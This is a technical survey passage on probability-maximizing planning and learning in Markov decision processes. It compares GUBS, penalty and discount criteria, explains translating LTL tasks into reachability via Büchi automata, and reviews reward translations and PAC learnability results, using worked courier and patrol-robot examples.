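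At the two weaker currents, the three methods offered similar combinations of cost and goal probability. At the strongest current, GUBS gave a lower probability of success than the other two for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attributed this to risk aversion, but their utility function favors taking risks with cost. An agent with this function prefers an even chance of paying 0 or 20, with an average utility of about 0.57, to paying 10 for certain, with a utility of about 0.37. It will accept a higher average cost for a chance of a very low cost. When Freire and Delgado replaced the 0.1 in the exponent with smaller values, down to 0.01, the utility curve became straighter and the results improved.

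The comparison also favors the penalty method because that method minimizes a weighted sum of average cost and failure probability, and Freire and Delgado judged the results by nearly the same two quantities.

The 2019 tests changed the river so that no route was completely safe. Each step along the bank carried a 0.01 probability of falling in, and the current was strong. With K = 1, Freire and colleagues compared the eGUBS policy with one that maximized goal probability first:

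| Length of river | Probability first | eGUBS |
|---|---|---|
| 50 squares | 0.921 at an average cost of 47.8 | 0.917 at an average cost of 38.7 |
| 100 squares | 0.961 at an average cost of 94.0 | 0.959 at an average cost of 61.6 |

The costs are averages over successful runs. On the longer river, eGUBS reduced the cost by about a third and increased failures by about 5 percent, from 39 to 41 per thousand attempts. These are good trades for most purposes, but they come from a problem built to have a long, safe detour.

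### Choosing D, K or a discount factor

Crispino compares the criteria by what they guarantee on every problem. A criterion guarantees a share α if it never prefers a policy whose goal probability is less than α times that of an alternative. Lexicographic criteria guarantee a share of 1. With a utility that ranges from 0 to 1, GUBS guarantees any chosen share α below 1 if K is at least α / (1 − α). No value of D guarantees a share above 0, because the only way to reach the goal may cost more than D.

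Discounting has the same weakness. If a dead end costs 1 per step forever, its discounted total is 1 / (1 − γ), so the discount factor implicitly sets the penalty for failure. With γ below 0.999, an agent would prefer the dead end to a single step that costs 1,000 and certainly reaches the goal. The courier would choose "careful" only if γ were above about 0.9995. The implicit penalty also depends on the costs the model assigns after a failure, as in the earlier example of the two pairs of doors.

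K is easier to set if the user only wants such a guarantee. But K alone does not determine the trade-off, because the user must also choose a utility function that suits the scale of the costs. Suppose the courier's costs are changed from dollars to cents, so that "direct" costs 100 and "careful" costs 2,000, while the utility function stays the same. Both costs now lie on the flat part of the utility curve, and the K needed for "careful" falls from 84.5 to about 0.005, although the delivery is the same. Rescaling the utility function fixes this, but D must also be rescaled when the units change.

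A criterion that always secures some share of the best probability must accept whatever cost that share requires. With K = 100, the courier chooses "careful" at any cost, even 20 million, because its utility can't fall below 0 and the bonus for the extra 0.009 in probability outweighs everything that "direct" could save. GUBS can reject high costs for very small gains in probability, but it has no upper limit on the cost it accepts for larger gains. With a penalty, the limit is always D × δ.

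Defenders of the penalty can therefore argue that the lack of a guarantee is often an advantage. If replacing a lost parcel and compensating the customer costs 500, then D should be 500, and the courier should go directly. An agent that gives up when success would cost more than 500 does what its owner wants. The user only has to state the cost of a failure in the same units as the other costs. Standard solvers can then find the policy, which doesn't need to keep track of past spending.

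They can also object to how GUBS treats that spending. A courier with K = 50 chooses differently after spending 6 units, even though its available actions, their costs and their chances of success have not changed. This looks like the sunk-cost fallacy to someone who thinks only future costs should matter. In expected utility theory, however, the agent cares about the total cost of the run, and an extra 19 units may matter less when the total is already high. Whether they do depends on the user: a traveler may already be so late that another hour hardly matters, but a delivery company that pays for every hour has little reason to give the last hour less weight than the first.

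Crispino and colleagues mention one other criterion, α-MCMP, that can guarantee any chosen share α of P*. MCMP minimizes average cost among the safest policies, and α-MCMP modifies its linear program to require a goal probability of exactly α × P* instead of P*. The resulting policy doesn't depend on the cost already incurred, but it may give up at random to avoid exceeding the target. With α = 0.95, the courier's target is about 0.949. The lowest-cost policy that meets it has the courier go directly about 96 percent of the time and otherwise abandon the parcel at the start, which reduces the average cost by 0.04 units per delivery.

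## Turning a temporal-logic task into a goal to reach

The planning methods described so far need a fixed set of goal states, but many tasks are not specified that way. A guard robot has to keep visiting two rooms for as long as it runs. A taxi has to pick up its passenger before driving to the destination, so arriving there is not enough. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such tasks. For any LTL task, a planner can build a larger MDP in which the maximum probability of satisfying the task equals the maximum probability of reaching a certain set of states. The planner can then apply the earlier methods to this larger MDP.

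### Tasks as formulas

An LTL formula describes an infinite run. The modeler labels each state with the basic facts that hold there, such as "delivered", "lost" or "A" for room A. Formulas combine these facts using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four operators about time:

| Formula | Name | Holds at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the following step |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
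| G p | always | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |

The courier's task is F delivered, and "never get lost" is G ¬lost. Patrolling two rooms is GF A ∧ GF B, which means that at every step a visit to each room still lies ahead, so the robot visits both infinitely often. The order of the operators matters, because FG A means that the robot eventually enters A and stays there.

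Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) write several standard reinforcement-learning tasks this way in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. Swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright has the form FG p, and reaching a goal without entering a bad state on the way is ¬bad U goal. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) test learning agents on a patrol task written as GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta). The robot has to keep returning to a blue and a green zone and never enter a yellow or magenta one.

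Each run either satisfies a formula φ or violates it. The value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies φ, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest value. For the formula F delivered ("eventually delivered"), this value is the ordinary probability of reaching the goal.

### An automaton to track progress

A robot at a junction between rooms A and B must know which room it visited last, as well as its position, to decide which way to turn. An automaton supplies this memory with a finite set of states, reading the labels of the run one step at a time and changing state accordingly. In a Büchi automaton, some transitions are marked as accepting, and a run satisfies the formula if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

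The automaton for the patrol task needs only two states, "A is next" and "B is next". A visit to A moves it from "A is next" to "B is next", and a visit to B moves it back. If the transition back is the accepting one, a run takes it infinitely often exactly when the robot visits both rooms infinitely often.

This automaton is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the label it reads determine its next state. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express all of LTL, however. For example, FG p requires p to hold forever from some point on. A deterministic Büchi automaton for FG p would have to take an accepting transition after a long enough stretch of p, because p might continue forever. But p might fail right after each such transition, and the automaton would then accept a run in which p fails infinitely often.

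Nondeterministic automata, which offer a choice of transitions, can express every LTL formula but may give wrong probabilities. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes one that requires a guess about each letter, a or b, before it arrives. The automaton accepts every sequence of these letters because for each sequence there is a series of correct guesses. But if a fair coin picks the letters, the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0, so a planner using this automaton would compute a success probability of 0 for a task that every run satisfies.

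A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids both problems. Its first part has no accepting transitions, its second part is deterministic, and a run that enters the second part never leaves it. *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, constructs a version in which the only choices are when to jump to the second part and which "always" conditions to rely on from then on. For FG p, jumping commits the run to p holding from then on, so the run fails if p is ever false afterwards.

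The agent can make this choice without seeing the future. Under a policy with finite memory, the agent ends up with probability 1 in a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. If a condition has any chance of failing there, it will fail again and again. The set alone therefore determines which "always" conditions hold from then on. Sickert and colleagues prove that jumping late does no harm, so the agent can wait until it has entered such a set.

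### From the product to a set of goal states

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a suitable automaton.
2. Build the product MDP. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is a state of the automaton. An action moves s with its usual probabilities, and the labels of the new state determine the new q. A jump in the automaton becomes an extra action that changes q and leaves s alone.
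3. Find the maximal end components of the product, and keep those that contain an accepting transition.
4. Maximize the probability of reaching one of these accepting end components.

Step 3 works because every run settles in some end component with probability 1. In an accepting end component, the agent can try all the internal actions in rotation, so with probability 1 it takes every internal transition infinitely often, including the accepting one. An agent that settles in a component without an accepting transition fails.

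A planner can also use a larger goal set, the almost-sure winning region, which contains every product state from which some policy satisfies the task with probability 1. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) describes the classical way to compute it. The algorithm starts with all product states and keeps only those from which the agent can reach an accepting transition without any risk of leaving the current set. It repeats this on the smaller set until no more states are removed. The maximum probability of reaching the region equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component, because from every state in the region some policy reaches such a component with probability 1.

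*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the winning region depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are. Inside an end component, the agent can repeat an action indefinitely, so every outcome with nonzero probability will happen infinitely often, whether its probability is 0.1 or 10⁻⁹. A graph search can therefore find the region without using the probabilities, which matter only in step 4. But rounding a one-in-a-billion chance of failure down to zero can completely change the region and therefore the answer.

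The best policy in the product depends only on the current pair (s, q). In the original MDP, the same policy needs finite memory to keep track of the automaton state q.

### A patrol worked by hand

A robot starts in room A and has to keep visiting both A and B forever. Two corridors connect the rooms. In the first, the robot falls through the floor and is lost with probability 0.01 on every crossing. The second has an old footbridge that collapses on the first crossing with probability 0.1. If the bridge survives that crossing, it will hold forever.

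The model has five states: the robot in A or B with the bridge untested, the robot in A or B with the bridge proven, and the robot lost. Combining these with the two automaton states gives a product with ten states, six of which the robot can reach. The robot is lost in two of those six, which differ only in which room the robot must visit next.

No end component contains a crossing of the first corridor, because the crossing may end in the lost state, from which the robot cannot return. This leaves two kinds of end component. The robot stays lost forever in the non-accepting kind and walks back and forth over the proven bridge in the accepting kind.

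Step 4 then asks for the best chance of reaching the proven bridge. Let V(A) and V(B) be that chance from each room while the bridge is untested:

V(A) = max{0.9, 0.99 · V(B)}

V(B) = max{0.9, 0.99 · V(A)}

The solution is 0.9 for both, and the best policy is to try the bridge immediately. Crossing the first corridor once beforehand would lower the chance to 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891.

A robot that uses only the first corridor survives 100 crossings with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and 1,000 crossings with probability 0.00004. It patrols forever with probability 0. If engineers repaired the floor so that only one crossing in a million failed, the robot could expect a million crossings before an accident. The value of using only this corridor would still be 0, and the planner would still send the robot over the bridge. If they removed the risk entirely, the value would be 1.

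The formula also puts no limit on the time between visits, so a robot that rests for longer and longer between crossings of the proven bridge has the same value as one that never rests. *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (Guo and Zavlanos, 2017) discourages such delays by minimizing the average cost per step once the robot is inside an accepting end component. Total cost could not distinguish between patrols because it would be infinite for all of them.

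### The size of the automaton

The automaton usually adds the most computation. If the original model has N states and the automaton has m, the product can have up to N × m states, so doubling a small automaton can add millions of states. In the worst case, m is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Sickert and colleagues give a family of formulas with length proportional to n² for which even the smallest limit-deterministic automaton needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5.

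No algorithm can avoid this growth in general. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) notes that the problem for MDPs is in 2EXPTIME, with a matching lower bound. If the model offers no choices, as when evaluating a fixed policy, the problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013), so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

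Formulas that people write are often much easier to translate. Sickert and colleagues compared their translation with two tools that produce deterministic Rabin automata, an older standard with a more complicated acceptance condition. For a combination of three fairness conditions, each of the form GF a ∨ FG b, their automaton had 9 states. One Rabin tool needed 198 states, and the other ran out of time or memory. But on a mixed collection of 359 formulas, their translation produced 9,518 states in total, similar to the 10,616 from the better of the two Rabin tools. Model checkers such as PRISM avoid some of this work by storing ready-made automata for the most common properties, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* explains.

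Tasks that end are simpler to handle because they can be written in LTLf, a variant that uses the same operators on finite runs. LTLf formulas translate into deterministic finite automata, which accept a run if it ends in an accepting state. Zhang and colleagues use this version. The goal states are the product states whose automaton part is accepting, so the planner can skip step 3. For the taxi, the formula F(pickup ∧ F dropoff) needs an automaton with three states: waiting for the pickup, waiting for the drop-off, and done. These automata can also grow doubly exponentially, but the tools for building and using them work well enough that researchers are extending these tools to endless tasks. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates LTL into LTLf+, an extended logic that can express everything LTL can but relies mostly on finite automata.

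### When every policy has value zero

If the building has no second corridor, every patrol ends in an accident. Every policy then has value 0, so the objective does not distinguish a robot that walks carefully from one that runs into walls.

The same thing happens with G safe whenever each step carries a risk of at least h, for some fixed h above 0, whatever the agent does. The chance of surviving n steps is at most (1 − h)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. A policy with a one-in-a-million risk per step therefore ties at 0 with a policy that fails half the time. Littman and colleagues show that the tie breaks only if some action is perfectly safe, and then only that action is close to optimal.

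The risk can be far too small to notice. Ehlers, Moarref and Topcu (2016), in *Risk-Averse ω-regular Markov Decision Process Control*, model a robot that patrols a workspace of 70 by 40 cells. Each attempt to turn fails with probability 0.2, and the robot then keeps going straight. From any position, 35 failures in a row are enough to cause a crash, so the chance of crashing within any 35 steps is at least 0.2³⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. This bound alone proves that all policies have value 0. The planner would have to build a product with 366,015 states to compare the policies, and they would all tie.

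Breaking ties in success probability by cost, as MCMP does, can make the result worse. If the highest success probability is 0, every policy attains it, and the lowest-cost policy is to give up at the start.

The specification's writer can test for this problem before solving anything. In a finite model, the best value is above 0 exactly when the agent can reach an accepting end component from the start, which a graph search can check. Similar results hold for systems with continuous states, such as a drone's position and speed. For systems with random disturbances of limited size, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that the chance of staying in a closed, bounded safe region forever is positive from some starting state if and only if the region contains a smaller set that no possible disturbance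 can push the system out of. A modeler who replaces bounded wind gusts with Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, can therefore accidentally reduce the value of "always safe" to 0.

### Changing the task so that policies differ

If the task has an end, the simplest repair is to replace "always" with "until". The courier doesn't need to keep the parcel safe forever, only until delivery, and ¬lost U delivered has a best value of 0.999. A patrol has no natural end, so the specification must change in some other way, and each change can favor a different corridor:

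| Objective | First corridor | Second corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol forever | 0 | 0.9 |
| Survive 10 crossings | 0.904 | 0.9 |
| Survive 100 crossings | 0.366 | 0.9 |
| Discounted "never lost", λ = 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.901 |
| Discounted "never lost", λ = 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Lowest chance of reaching the next goal | 0.980 | 0.9 |

A finite-horizon objective counts only the first H steps, so it ignores later risks, and the policy may depend on the time left. *Verifiable Mission Planning For Space Operations* (2025) takes this approach for spacecraft, maximizing the reward collected over the mission while requiring safety with probability at least 1 − δ. In the robot example, the first corridor is the better choice for up to 10 crossings. If the robot makes 10 crossings a day and plans each morning for that day only, it will choose the first corridor every morning and survive ten days with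 probability 0.37, compared with 0.9 if it used the bridge.

The formula may also need rewriting. Alur and colleagues point out that on a finite run, GF p and FG p both mean that p holds at the last step. The patrol formula GF A ∧ GF B would thus require the robot to finish in both rooms at once, which is impossible. "Always safe" becomes too easy to satisfy if the agent may decide when the run ends, because it can stop immediately. Specifying a finite patrol requires a set number of visits to each room, such as fifty, which makes the automaton larger. Ehlers and colleagues note that setting a maximum time between visits forces the robot to trade safety against the length of each round.

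Discounted LTL still evaluates infinite runs, but it gives each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. With a discount factor λ below 1, "always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and "eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n. Later failures and earlier successes score higher, so policies that all eventually fail no longer tie. But λ now determines how much the distant future matters. In the patrol, the robot prefers the bridge only if λ is above about 0.91.

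Discounting can also give a contradictory task a positive score. No run satisfies "p always holds, and p eventually fails", so its LTL value is 0, but Alur and colleagues show that the discounted version rewards an agent for keeping p true for a while and then making it false. With λ = 0.99, the best time to switch is after 69 steps, for a score of about 0.5. The agent has to count those steps, and a larger λ would require more memory. If different operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory. Littman and colleagues instead let each operator expire at random, so "always safe" means "safe until the operator expires". For a single "always", this ranks policies the same way discounting does.

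Ehlers and colleagues keep the endless task but change what the planner maximizes. Their criterion maximizes the lowest probability of getting from one goal to the next. This works well for their robot, which can't avoid an eventual crash. In the patrol, however, it selects the first corridor, where a round trip succeeds with probability 0.98, because the first crossing of the bridge succeeds with probability only 0.9. It therefore selects a route that is certain to fail eventually over one that will probably never fail. It is safer to use the criterion only after checking that no accepting end component can be reached.

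If the robot can recover from a failure, the planner can limit how often failures happen. Guo and Zavlanos minimize how often the robot enters bad states when no policy can avoid them forever. *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU* (Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský, 2015) extends the logic so that a formula can require an event to happen with a certain frequency. These methods suit a cleaning robot that sometimes bumps into furniture, but not the patrol robot in the first corridor. Once the patrol robot falls through the floor, it stays in the lost state, so its long-run frequency of failure is 1 no matter how carefully it walked before.

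## Learning a probability-maximizing policy when the odds are unknown

The planning methods described so far require the probability that each action leads to each state. A learning agent knows the states and actions but starts without these probabilities. It learns where an action leads by trying it, in the world or in a simulator. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can train such an agent, but they maximize reward rather than the probability of success. Researchers have looked for ways to translate one objective into the other, and have proved that some translations cannot exist.

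### The usual recipe

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the approach that most papers take to temporal-logic tasks:

1. Form the product MDP from the model and the task's automaton. The agent can do this without knowing any probabilities, by updating the automaton's state after each step it observes.
2. Attach rewards to the product's transitions so that a high total reward roughly corresponds to satisfying the task. A simple choice is a reward of 1 for every accepting transition.
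3. Run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. This number estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After a step from s to s′ that earns a reward r, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards a new one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

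The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks with experience, and γ is the discount factor. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge to the correct discounted rewards. But the policy with the highest discounted reward may not be the one most likely to reach the goal.

### How discounting changes the choice

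Discounting can favor a quick route over a safer one, as the opening section showed. If the courier's costs are time steps, "careful" delivers the parcel 19 steps later than "direct". The courier then prefers "careful" only if γ¹⁹ exceeds 0.99/0.999, so γ must be above about 0.9995. If "careful" instead succeeded with probability 0.9900001, γ would have to be within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of 1.

A user who knew the odds and the travel times could calculate a suitable γ, but in most problems the delay depends on the unknown odds. In the earlier doorbell example, ringing repeatedly delivers the parcel with probability 0.9 but takes a million rings on average to get a response. Handing the parcel to a stranger succeeds at once with probability 0.5. A discounting courier rings the doorbell only if γ is above about 0.9999992. If the customer and the thief each responded a hundred times less often, delivery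 would be just as likely, but γ would have to be a hundred times closer to 1.

Alur and colleagues prove that no combination of rewards and discount factor, chosen without knowing the probabilities, always leads to a policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal. Their proof uses a model with two actions, one that leads towards the goal and one that leads to a waiting room.

In one version of the model, the first action always reaches the goal and the waiting room has no exit, so a correct reward function must score the first action higher by some margin ε. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step t are together worth less than ε/2.

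The odds could also be slightly different, with the first action failing with a tiny probability and an agent in the waiting room having a tiny chance of moving to the goal at each step. The second action is then better, because an agent in the waiting room will eventually reach the goal with probability 1. But at step t it will probably still be in the waiting room, so the scores hardly change, and the first action still scores higher under the reward function.

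The theorem holds even for rewards that depend on the agent's whole history, and a similar proof covers tasks such as "never enter a bad state". It assumes that the translation does not change the model. Some translations instead add states or transitions that the agent can simulate without knowing the odds. Alur and colleagues show that even these cannot be robust if they use discounted rewards. A translation is robust if every policy that nearly maximizes the reward also nearly maximizes the probability of success. Robustness matters because training usually stops at a policy that is only nearly optimal.

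### Rewarding acceptance without rewarding frequency

For endless tasks, such as patrolling, a reward for each accepting transition also favors taking these transitions frequently, which the task does not require. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to accept once every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 chance of accepting at every step and a 0.5 chance of never accepting. The first is better for the task, but its average reward per step is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

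An earlier method, published by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, used Rabin automata, which have several pairs of conditions. A run has to satisfy only one pair. The method turned each pair into its own reward function, with rewards for good transitions and penalties for bad ones. Hahn and colleagues found a four-cell grid on which this fails. The agent has to settle forever in either of two good cells without ever entering a bad one. Its first move takes it to one of the good cells at random, and it can succeed with certainty by staying there. But each reward function rewards only one of the good cells, so an agent that lands in the other keeps moving and risks entering a bad cell. If each move is equally likely to go either way, the agent's overall probability of success is 2/3.

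Hahn and colleagues' own method uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and adds a sink state to the product. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it goes to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues normally with probability ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The agent's new goal is to reach the sink. A run with N accepting transitions gets there with probability 1 − ζᴺ, which equals 1 if N is infinite, no matter how rarely those transitions occur.

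But a run that accepts many times and then fails also has a good chance of reaching the sink. Let f be the average number of accepting transitions a policy takes before its run settles into its long-term behavior. The probability of reaching the sink is at least the policy's true probability of success, and at most (1 − ζ) · f higher. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the method finds an optimal policy whenever (1 − ζ) · f_max is less than δ, where f_max is the largest value of f and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. Both f_max and δ depend on the unknown probabilities.

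The value of ζ can change which policy is learned. The previous section's patrol robot chooses between a corridor that is slightly risky on every crossing and a bridge that is risky only on the first. Suppose each patrol round contains one accepting transition, on arrival in room B. With ζ = 0.8, a robot that always uses the corridor reaches the sink with probability 0.917, compared with 0.9 for the bridge. The learner therefore chooses the corridor, although its true value is 0. It uses the bridge from the start only if ζ is above about 0.909.

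If engineers repaired the floor so that only one crossing in a million failed, ζ would have to exceed 0.999991. Larger values of ζ slow learning because the agent reaches its goal less often. At 0.999991, a robot on the proven bridge would need about 111,000 rounds on average to reach the sink.

Later translations pay the agent sooner. In 2020, Hahn's group proposed rewarding every accepting transition directly. Bozkurt and colleagues, also in 2020, used two discount factors, one for accepting states and another, much closer to 1, for all other states. The "eventual discounting" that Voloshin and colleagues proposed in 2023 discounts only when the agent accepts, so the time between acceptances costs nothing. If each acceptance earns 1 − ζ and multiplies later rewards by ζ, a run with N acceptances earns

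(1 − ζ) · (1 + ζ + ζ² + … + ζᴺ⁻¹) = 1 − ζᴺ.

This is exactly the run's probability of reaching the sink. The rewards arrive earlier, but the policies rank in the same order, so ζ has to pass the same threshold. With two discount factors, both must be close enough to 1, and the one for ordinary states must be much closer. Chang and Bansal object to such translations because nobody can certify a fixed choice of parameters without knowing the transition probabilities.

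As an exception, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory for Hahn and colleagues' method if some policy satisfies the task with probability 1. Their tests show that the choice can still matter in practice. In a model with 41 states, the agent chooses between two chains. The first has accepting transitions along its whole length but none after it ends, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting end component. With a small ζ, Q-learning gave the two chains equal values after 20,000 episodes, so the resulting policy chose at random and succeeded half the time. Once ζ was large enough, the success probability jumped to 1.

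### Two doorbells and an undetected probability

All of these methods could still be useful if we could tell when a learner had enough samples. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and can calculate in advance how many samples the algorithm needs. After that many samples, it returns a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ.

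Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no algorithm can offer this for most temporal-logic tasks. In a courier version of their central example, a house has two doorbells. Each ring of one bell brings the customer to the door with probability p, and each ring of the other brings a thief with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The courier doesn't know which bell is which.

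Always ringing the right bell delivers the parcel with probability 1, however small p is, because the customer comes eventually. Always ringing the wrong one delivers it with probability 0. After N practice rings, the courier has seen nobody with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and then it can only guess. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ whichever bell is the customer's, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

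For δ = 0.05, the courier needs at least 230 rings if p is 0.01, about 2.3 million if p is one in a million, and about 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Since the courier doesn't know p, no number of rings is enough for every case.

The same argument works for "never meet the thief", and Yang and colleagues extend it to every LTL formula whose truth cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. For each such formula, they find a pattern of labels that the agent can repeat any number of times without determining whether the run will satisfy the formula. They attach this pattern to the waiting part of the model, so that one of the two rare exits leads to satisfying the formula and the other to violating it. A better simulator would not help, because the proof holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state at any time.

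Tasks with a deadline are learnable. If p were one in a billion and the courier had only 100 rings to make the delivery, its chance of success would be at most one in ten million with either bell, so choosing the wrong bell would make almost no difference. Without a deadline, an event too rare to show up in training can determine whether the task succeeds.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this example, counting a policy as good if its success probability was within 0.1 of the best. They varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and allowed up to 100,000 samples. For Bozkurt and colleagues' method, the number of samples needed to find a good policy 90 percent of the time rose steeply as p fell. The other algorithms behaved similarly.

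### What a known limit makes possible

No learner can give a PAC guarantee for the two doorbells, because p can be arbitrarily small. A guarantee is possible if the user can rule out very small probabilities. Suppose the courier knows that every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.001. If it tries an action 2,995 times without seeing a particular outcome, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the outcome is impossible. In this way, it can work out the model's graph, including the end components, to any chosen level of confidence.

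It then has to estimate the probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues do this with a method that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger introduced in 2019. If the agent has tried an action n times, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability of each outcome within

c = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed frequency, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner subtracts c from every frequency, which leaves some probability unassigned. To compute a lower bound on success, it assumes that the unassigned probability leads to failure, and for an upper bound it assumes that it leads to the goal. Interval iteration on the collapsed model then gives bounds on P*.

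For the courier, telling "direct" from "careful" this way takes about 91,000 trials of each, because the two success probabilities differ by only 0.009 and c must fall to half that difference. Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials than necessary here because it doesn't account for how little outcomes vary when the success probability is close to 1. A test that accounted for this could need only roughly a thousand trials of each.

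Other known quantities can replace the smallest probability. Fu and Topcu (2014) assume a known limit on how long the model takes to settle into its long-run behavior. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) use a mixing time, a related measure, and cover all LTL tasks. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) use an expected conditional distance, the average number of steps successful runs take to reach the goal. In the doorbell example, this distance is 1/p, so a limit of 1,000 steps rules out any p below 0.001.

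These guarantees hold only if the assumed limit is correct. If the user declares a smallest probability of 0.001 but an action leads to a trap one time in a million, the learner may well classify the trap as impossible and report a success probability of 1 with high confidence. For very reliable systems, users are least likely to know a limit for the probabilities that matter most.

Ashok and colleagues' algorithm can also run for a fixed time and report how large ε still is. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε may be 1, which would make the guarantee uninformative.

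### Average rewards and regret

Without a known limit, a learner can still have an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that its policies approach the best one as training continues forever, but with no guarantee of how soon.

One way to maximize the probability of reaching the goal is to replace discounted reward with the average reward per step over an infinite run. Suppose the courier receives a reward of 1 for each step after delivering the parcel and 0 for every other step. The delay before delivery doesn't affect the long-run average, so "careful" scores 0.999, "direct" scores 0.99 and waiting forever scores 0. Alur and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind work for every task of reaching a goal or avoiding bad states.

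They do not carry over so easily to tasks like "visit b again and again". The natural tool for such tasks is a reward machine, an automaton that reads the labels of the run and gives rewards. Alur and colleagues show that no reward machine designed without reference to the particular model can work. The machine has to give a noticeably higher average reward for visiting b at every step than for never visiting it. Suppose one action leads to a visit at every step but fails with a small probability, while another is certain to lead to visits, but only once every billion steps. The second is better for the task. But the machine has only finitely many states and spends nearly all its time reading steps without a visit, so the second action's average reward is almost the same as for never visiting b, and lower than the first action's.

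This left open whether a machine built for a model's particular states and actions could do better. Le and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could, and gave the first algorithm with an asymptotic guarantee for all of LTL. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. Palasamudram and colleagues object that it has no implementation, and that its analysis depends on the discount factors rather than the model and so doesn't indicate when the algorithm will find a good policy. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also works with average rewards, and uses good-for-MDPs automata to describe tasks that continue forever.

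Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) instead bound the learner's regret, meaning the total success probability it loses during training by not using the best policy. They guarantee that the average regret per episode shrinks towards 0. Unlike an asymptotic guarantee, this covers performance during training. But it allows the learner to keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. For example, if a courier chose "direct" on deliveries 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and "careful" on all others, its average regret would still shrink to 0.

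### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm, from May 2026, rules this out. With probability 1, there is some stage of training after which it outputs only optimal policies. The idea is to guess the smallest transition probability and to keep lowering the guess. In stage k, the algorithm does the following:

1. It sets three numbers to 1/2ᵏ: the guess p_k, the tolerance ε_k and the permitted failure probability δ_k.
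2. It runs a large number of simulations, N_k, and counts where each action leads. It usually takes the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but sometimes picks one at random.
3. It collapses the sets of states that appear to be end components, assuming that no possible outcome is rarer than p_k.
4. It computes lower and upper bounds on the success probabilities and outputs the policy that looks best.

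The early stages may return any policy. Once p_k falls below the true smallest probability, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Once ε_k also falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within ε_k of the best must be optimal. From then on, stage k fails with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

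For the courier, the smallest probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.009. The guess first falls below 0.001 at stage 10, when it is 1/1,024, and the tolerance is already smaller than the gap. The chance that any stage from the tenth onwards outputs the wrong policy is at most 1/512. If "careful" succeeded with probability 0.9900001, the same guarantee would start at stage 24.

But the courier cannot know that it has reached stage 10, because that depends on the probabilities it is trying to learn. Palasamudram and colleagues use the number of states and actions and the denominators of the probabilities to derive a minimum size for the gap. For the courier, this minimum is about 6 × 10⁻⁶², so it would guarantee an optimal policy only from stage 204.

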